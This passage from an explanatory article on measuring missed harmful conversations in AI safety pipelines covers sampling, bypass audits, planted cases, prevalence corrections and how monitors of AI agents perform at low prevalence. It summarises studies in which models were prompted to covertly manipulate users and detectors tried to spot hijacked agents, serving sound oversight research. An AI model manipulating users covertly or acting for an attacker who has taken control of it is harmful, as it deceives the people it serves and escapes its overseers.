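Someone who reads only flagged conversations sees harm often, so its rarity should have little effect on them. Rarity should matter most for someone who checks unflagged conversations to see what the pipeline missed, because only about one in 36,000 of those is harmful. The experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that mixing in known harmful conversations, and telling reviewers when they miss one, could help with that job. This adds false alarms, but they are easier to tolerate in an audit, where a second reviewer can check each one before anybody acts on it.

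## Can the missed cases be counted?

A team can estimate how many harmful conversations its pipeline misses, but reading a random sample of all the conversations it passed as harmless is usually far too slow. The team can get an estimate faster by using risk scores, letting some conversations bypass the gate, or planting harmful conversations.

### Ten harmful conversations among 900,000

In the running example, the gate rejects 899,920 conversations, of which 10 are harmful. If a reviewer reads $n$ rejected conversations chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one harmful one is

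$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{899{,}920}\right)^n.$$

Reviewing 10,000 conversations gives only about a 10% chance of finding at least one missed case. Raising that chance to 95% requires reviewing about 270,000 conversations, which takes one person more than two years of full-time work at a minute each.

In the smaller check, the reviewer will therefore most likely find no harmful conversations, which proves very little. When a random sample of $n$ items contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. For a sample of 10,000 conversations, that is 0.03%, so the gate could have rejected up to 270 harmful conversations. It passed 90 harmful ones, so its recall could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

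The second stage's misses are much easier to find. The stage clears about 99,900 conversations, of which 18 are harmful, and a random check of 10,000 cleared conversations has a better than 80% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Harm is 16 times as common among the cleared conversations as among the gate's rejects, because the gate has already removed most of the harmless ones. A team can apply the same idea to the gate's rejects by checking the more suspicious ones more often.

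### Checking suspicious items more often

Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate what share of the views on its platform go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the process:

1. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.
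2. The system draws a random sample in which riskier and more widely viewed items have a higher chance of selection.
3. A language model labels each sampled item by following a written policy.
4. The system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so that the risky items don't count for too much.

Item $j$, with $C_j$ views and risk score $s_j$, has the sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

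Pinterest sets both $\nu$ and $\gamma$ to 1. A team that wanted every conversation to count equally could set $\nu$ to 0. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every item some chance of selection, because reweighting cannot correct for items that could never be selected.

Suppose the highest-scoring 90,000 of the gate's rejects contain seven of the ten harmful conversations. A reviewer reads 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the remaining 810,000. The chance of finding at least one harmful conversation rises from about 10% to 34%. Each harmful conversation found in the first group counts as 18 (90,000 / 5,000), and each one found in the second counts as 162 (810,000 / 5,000). Over many repeated samples, the estimates average ten, the correct total, but a single estimate might be 0, 18 or 162.

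In production, choosing items by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

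Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that had become much worse at distinguishing violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 63% wider. A poor score makes this kind of audit less precise, whereas in a gate it causes misses that nobody sees. The audit can still fail in practice if the gate gave violations very low scores, because most samples won't include any of those conversations.

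### Sending a random share past the gate

A *random bypass* sends a small share of all conversations to the last stage regardless of the gate's output. The team still records that output, so it can see which of the last stage's flags the gate would have prevented.

This can leave reviewers with much less to read. In the running example, the second stage catches 80% of harmful conversations, so it would have to process about 337,000 rejected conversations to have a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful one. It would flag about 340, nearly all of them false alarms, and reviewers would read those instead of 270,000 conversations.

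A 5% bypass requires more computing because, for each million conversations, it adds about 45,000 to the roughly 100,000 that the second stage already processes. The team needs 7.5 million conversations to reach the 95% chance. Each confirmed miss then represents 20 rejected conversations, and dividing the estimate by 0.8 adds those that the second stage would also miss.

Sharma and colleagues found in a similar check that their screen dropped 12% of moderate and severe cases, but they ran it on conversations that users had rated instead of a random sample. A random bypass would also help with gated data like that of Phang and colleagues by replacing some of the automatic "no" entries with a model's actual answers.

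### Planting known cases and changing the order

A team can also add known harmful conversations to the pipeline's input and count how many it flags. Suppose the team adds 300 and the pipeline flags 216, or 72%. Reviewers then read the 172 real conversations the pipeline flagged and confirm that 72 are harmful. Dividing 72 by 0.72 gives an estimate of 100 harmful conversations in the real traffic. With 300 added cases, uncertainty in the 72% rate alone gives a range of about 93 to 108.

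This method needs hundreds of harmful examples but no huge random sample. The planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, which would make the estimate too low. If they were so blatant that the pipeline caught 95% of them, the estimate would be only 76 missed cases.

Planted cases can also have unintended tell-tale signs. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that read logs of AI agents' actions and look for signs that an attacker has taken control. They measured how well each program ranked attacks above harmless runs, on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple text classifier scored 0.999 on the synthetic collection it was trained on and 0.520 on another collection. It had learned signs of how the first collection was made, such as the text "2026", which appeared in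 74% of the ordinary harmless training logs but only 5% of the logs with attacks. A safety classifier could likewise do well on planted cases if the same model wrote both those cases and the classifier's training data.

Running the questions in several orders reveals misses that the stopping rule causes. In the earlier first-match example, the list labelled 40 harmful conversations out of a million as ordinary tasks. A team that reran a random 100,000 of the million with the harm question first would expect to find four of those 40.

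The overlap between two orders can also give an estimate of what both miss, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. If one order finds $a$ harmful conversations, another finds $b$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{ab}{m}.$$

Suppose two orders find 90 and 80 of 100 harmful conversations. If their misses are independent, their finds overlap by 72 and the formula gives the correct total of 100. If the second order finds nothing that the first missed, the overlap is 80 and the formula gives 90, which leaves out the ten conversations that both missed. The second case may be closer to reality, because both orders use the same model and questions.

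### Correcting the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the fact that flagged items are a mixture of true cases and false alarms. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

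$$\text{flagged rate} = R\pi + F(1-\pi).$$

Epidemiologists call recall *sensitivity*, and they call $1 - F$ *specificity*. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the running example, the pipeline flags 0.0172% of conversations, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 99.99%. The correction gives

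$$\pi = \frac{0.000172 + 0.9999 - 1}{0.72 + 0.9999 - 1} = 0.0001,$$

or 100 harmful conversations in a million, which is correct.

The correction works here because the example gives the exact error rates. A real team has to estimate them, and small errors in the false positive rate change the result a lot. The table shows the estimated number of harmful conversations when the team gets that rate wrong. The last column is for the second stage running alone on all million conversations, where the false positive rate is 0.1%, ten times the prevalence.

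| False positive rate used | Two-stage pipeline | Second stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 169 | 725 |
| 10% too low | 114 | 225 |
| Correct | 100 | 100 |
| 10% too high | 86 | −25 |
| 50% too high | 31 | −526 |

For the second stage alone, using 0.11% instead of 0.10% makes the estimated number of harmful conversations negative. Errors in recall change the estimate much less. If the team thought the two-stage pipeline's recall was 60% instead of 72%, it would estimate 120 harmful conversations.

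Measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.01% to within about 10% would take nearly 400 false alarms, which means labelling almost four million benign conversations. Dobi and colleagues also found that the false positive rate is the main source of uncertainty when violations are rare. They use the correction only when false positives are a substantial part of the measured rate or when the labelling model's bias could look like a real trend. When a pipeline flags as few as 172 conversations, reviewers can avoid the problem by reading all of them, as in the method with planted cases.

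Edwards and colleagues use the example of an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. Corrected for these error rates, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and −1.0% with two.

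The same problem affected a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in 2020. The survey's original analysis estimated that 48,000 to 81,000 people had been infected. Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, handled uncertainty in the test's error rates differently and got a range of 5,000 to 70,000. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that even zero infections would fit the data if the false positive rate were high enough, although common sense ruled that out.

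One alternative takes the rate of harm in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how often the model flags items in the full data compared with that sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers this method alongside the Rogan-Gladen correction, which becomes unstable when a judge is only slightly better than chance. Rarity remains a problem for the alternative, because a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only one harmful conversation on average.

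### When error rates differ between groups

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the error rates from the validation study also hold for the new data. This assumption can fail even for human reviewers. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, reviewers classified recordings of industrial machinery. The analysis assumed that they wrongly flagged 5–10% of normal recordings in easy groups and 15–30% in the hardest group, and corrected each group separately.

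*Multicalibration* extends this idea by requiring a score to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. The groups might be conversations about code, conversations in Spanish and conversations about code in Spanish. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) forms such groups by clustering similar texts and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

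Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1% to a set of conversations, of which 80% are about code and 20% are about relationships. If 0.5% of the conversations about code and 3% of those about relationships are harmful, the score is right on average, because 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%. A month later, the two topics are equally common, so the true rate is 1.75%, but the average score is still 1%. A multicalibrated classifier would score the two topics at 0.5% and 3%, so its average score would rise to 1.75% without any new labels.

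Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, prove that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate when the mix of inputs changes in this way. In their simulation, the error of standard methods grew with the size of the change, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to the true value. The method also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment in different US states and in estimates based on a language model's classifications of political texts from four countries.

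The proof assumes that a conversation with given features, such as being about code, is as likely to be harmful next month as this month. A new kind of attack breaks that assumption. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) compares methods that assume different things stay stable, and a team has to choose the one that fits its situation. The Rogan-Gladen assumption of fixed error rates may fit better if the same kind of harm becomes more common, while multicalibration is better if the mix of topics changes.

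Linder and colleagues warn that the labelled data must cover the main ways future inputs might differ. This is hard when harm is rare, since even 100,000 random conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones, spread across all the groups.

### Detectors tested at low prevalence

Two studies from 2026 show how detectors that score well on balanced tests perform when their targets are rare. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models can spot hidden intentions in a chatbot's replies, such as covert advertising, emotional manipulation or claims that "most people" agree. They wrote instructions that made small models produce ten kinds of manipulation in response to certain topics, so they knew which replies should contain it. Half of the prompts triggered manipulation, and people checked a sample of the labels.

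The judges received a definition of the one kind of manipulation to look for, definitions of all ten kinds, or only a general request to look for manipulation. The table shows the share of manipulative replies each judge missed, followed by the share of clean replies it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | One definition | All ten definitions | No definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12%, 10% | 9%, 29% | 20%, 19% |
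| GPT-5.4 | 18%, 11% | 18%, 21% | 27%, 10% |
| o3 | 22%, 10% | 33%, 13% | 52%, 3% |

Without definitions, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, missed more than half of the manipulative replies. Much of the increase in misses probably came from a stricter threshold, because its false alarms also fell, from 10% to 3%. Its average rates imply that $d'$, which measures how well a model tells manipulative replies from clean ones, fell only from about 2.1 to 1.8. GPT-4.1's $d'$ fell more, from about 2.5 to 1.7. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, missed only 2% of manipulative replies without definitions but wrongly flagged 66% of clean ones.

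Even when a judge has the right definition, most of its flags can be false alarms. When GPT-4.1 looked for needlessly cautious replies, it caught 99% of them, with a precision of 82% on balanced data. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 19% if the prevalence were 5%, and about one flag in 2,200 would be correct if it were 0.01%. Srivastav and colleagues made the manipulation obvious and limited it to single replies, so subtler cases would probably be harder to find.

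In their study of hijacked agents, Abbasi and colleagues found that precision also depends heavily on what the harmless sessions look like. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one of their detectors would have a precision of only 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At that attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. That difference is about as large as the effect of raising the attack rate from 1% to 3%.

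A team that measures its false positive rate on bland conversations and uses it to correct a count from real traffic could therefore get the wrong answer even if prevalence has not changed. Better models do not remove this risk. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a released monitoring prompt with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had not been trained on either collection of sessions. At a 2% attack rate, the monitor's precision would be 32% on one collection and 5% on the other.

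### Someone has to recognize the harm

All of these methods depend on a final judge, human or model, that can recognize the harm. Sampling by risk score puts more harmful conversations in front of the judge, and a bypass takes them past the gate, but neither helps if the judge calls them harmless. Planted cases cover only the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant. Changing the order of the questions can't reveal a kind of harm that no question covers.

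The choice of judge can also change the count. Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a trained human reviewer, using policy experts' labels as the correct answers. For one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it. Switching between these models could make violations seem to have become more or less common, unless the team measured both models' error rates and corrected for them.

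A judge may notice a problem and have nowhere to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't estimate the number of missed defects here, because when nothing is flagged, its estimate is zero or less however many defects there are.

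The cause was partly the list of categories. A language model rated each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote such notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the model recorded 113 of them under "brand voice" because no category fitted. None of the notes affected the automatic check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories. A safety team could also have people read a sample of its judge's notes, including those on conversations the judge labelled harmless.
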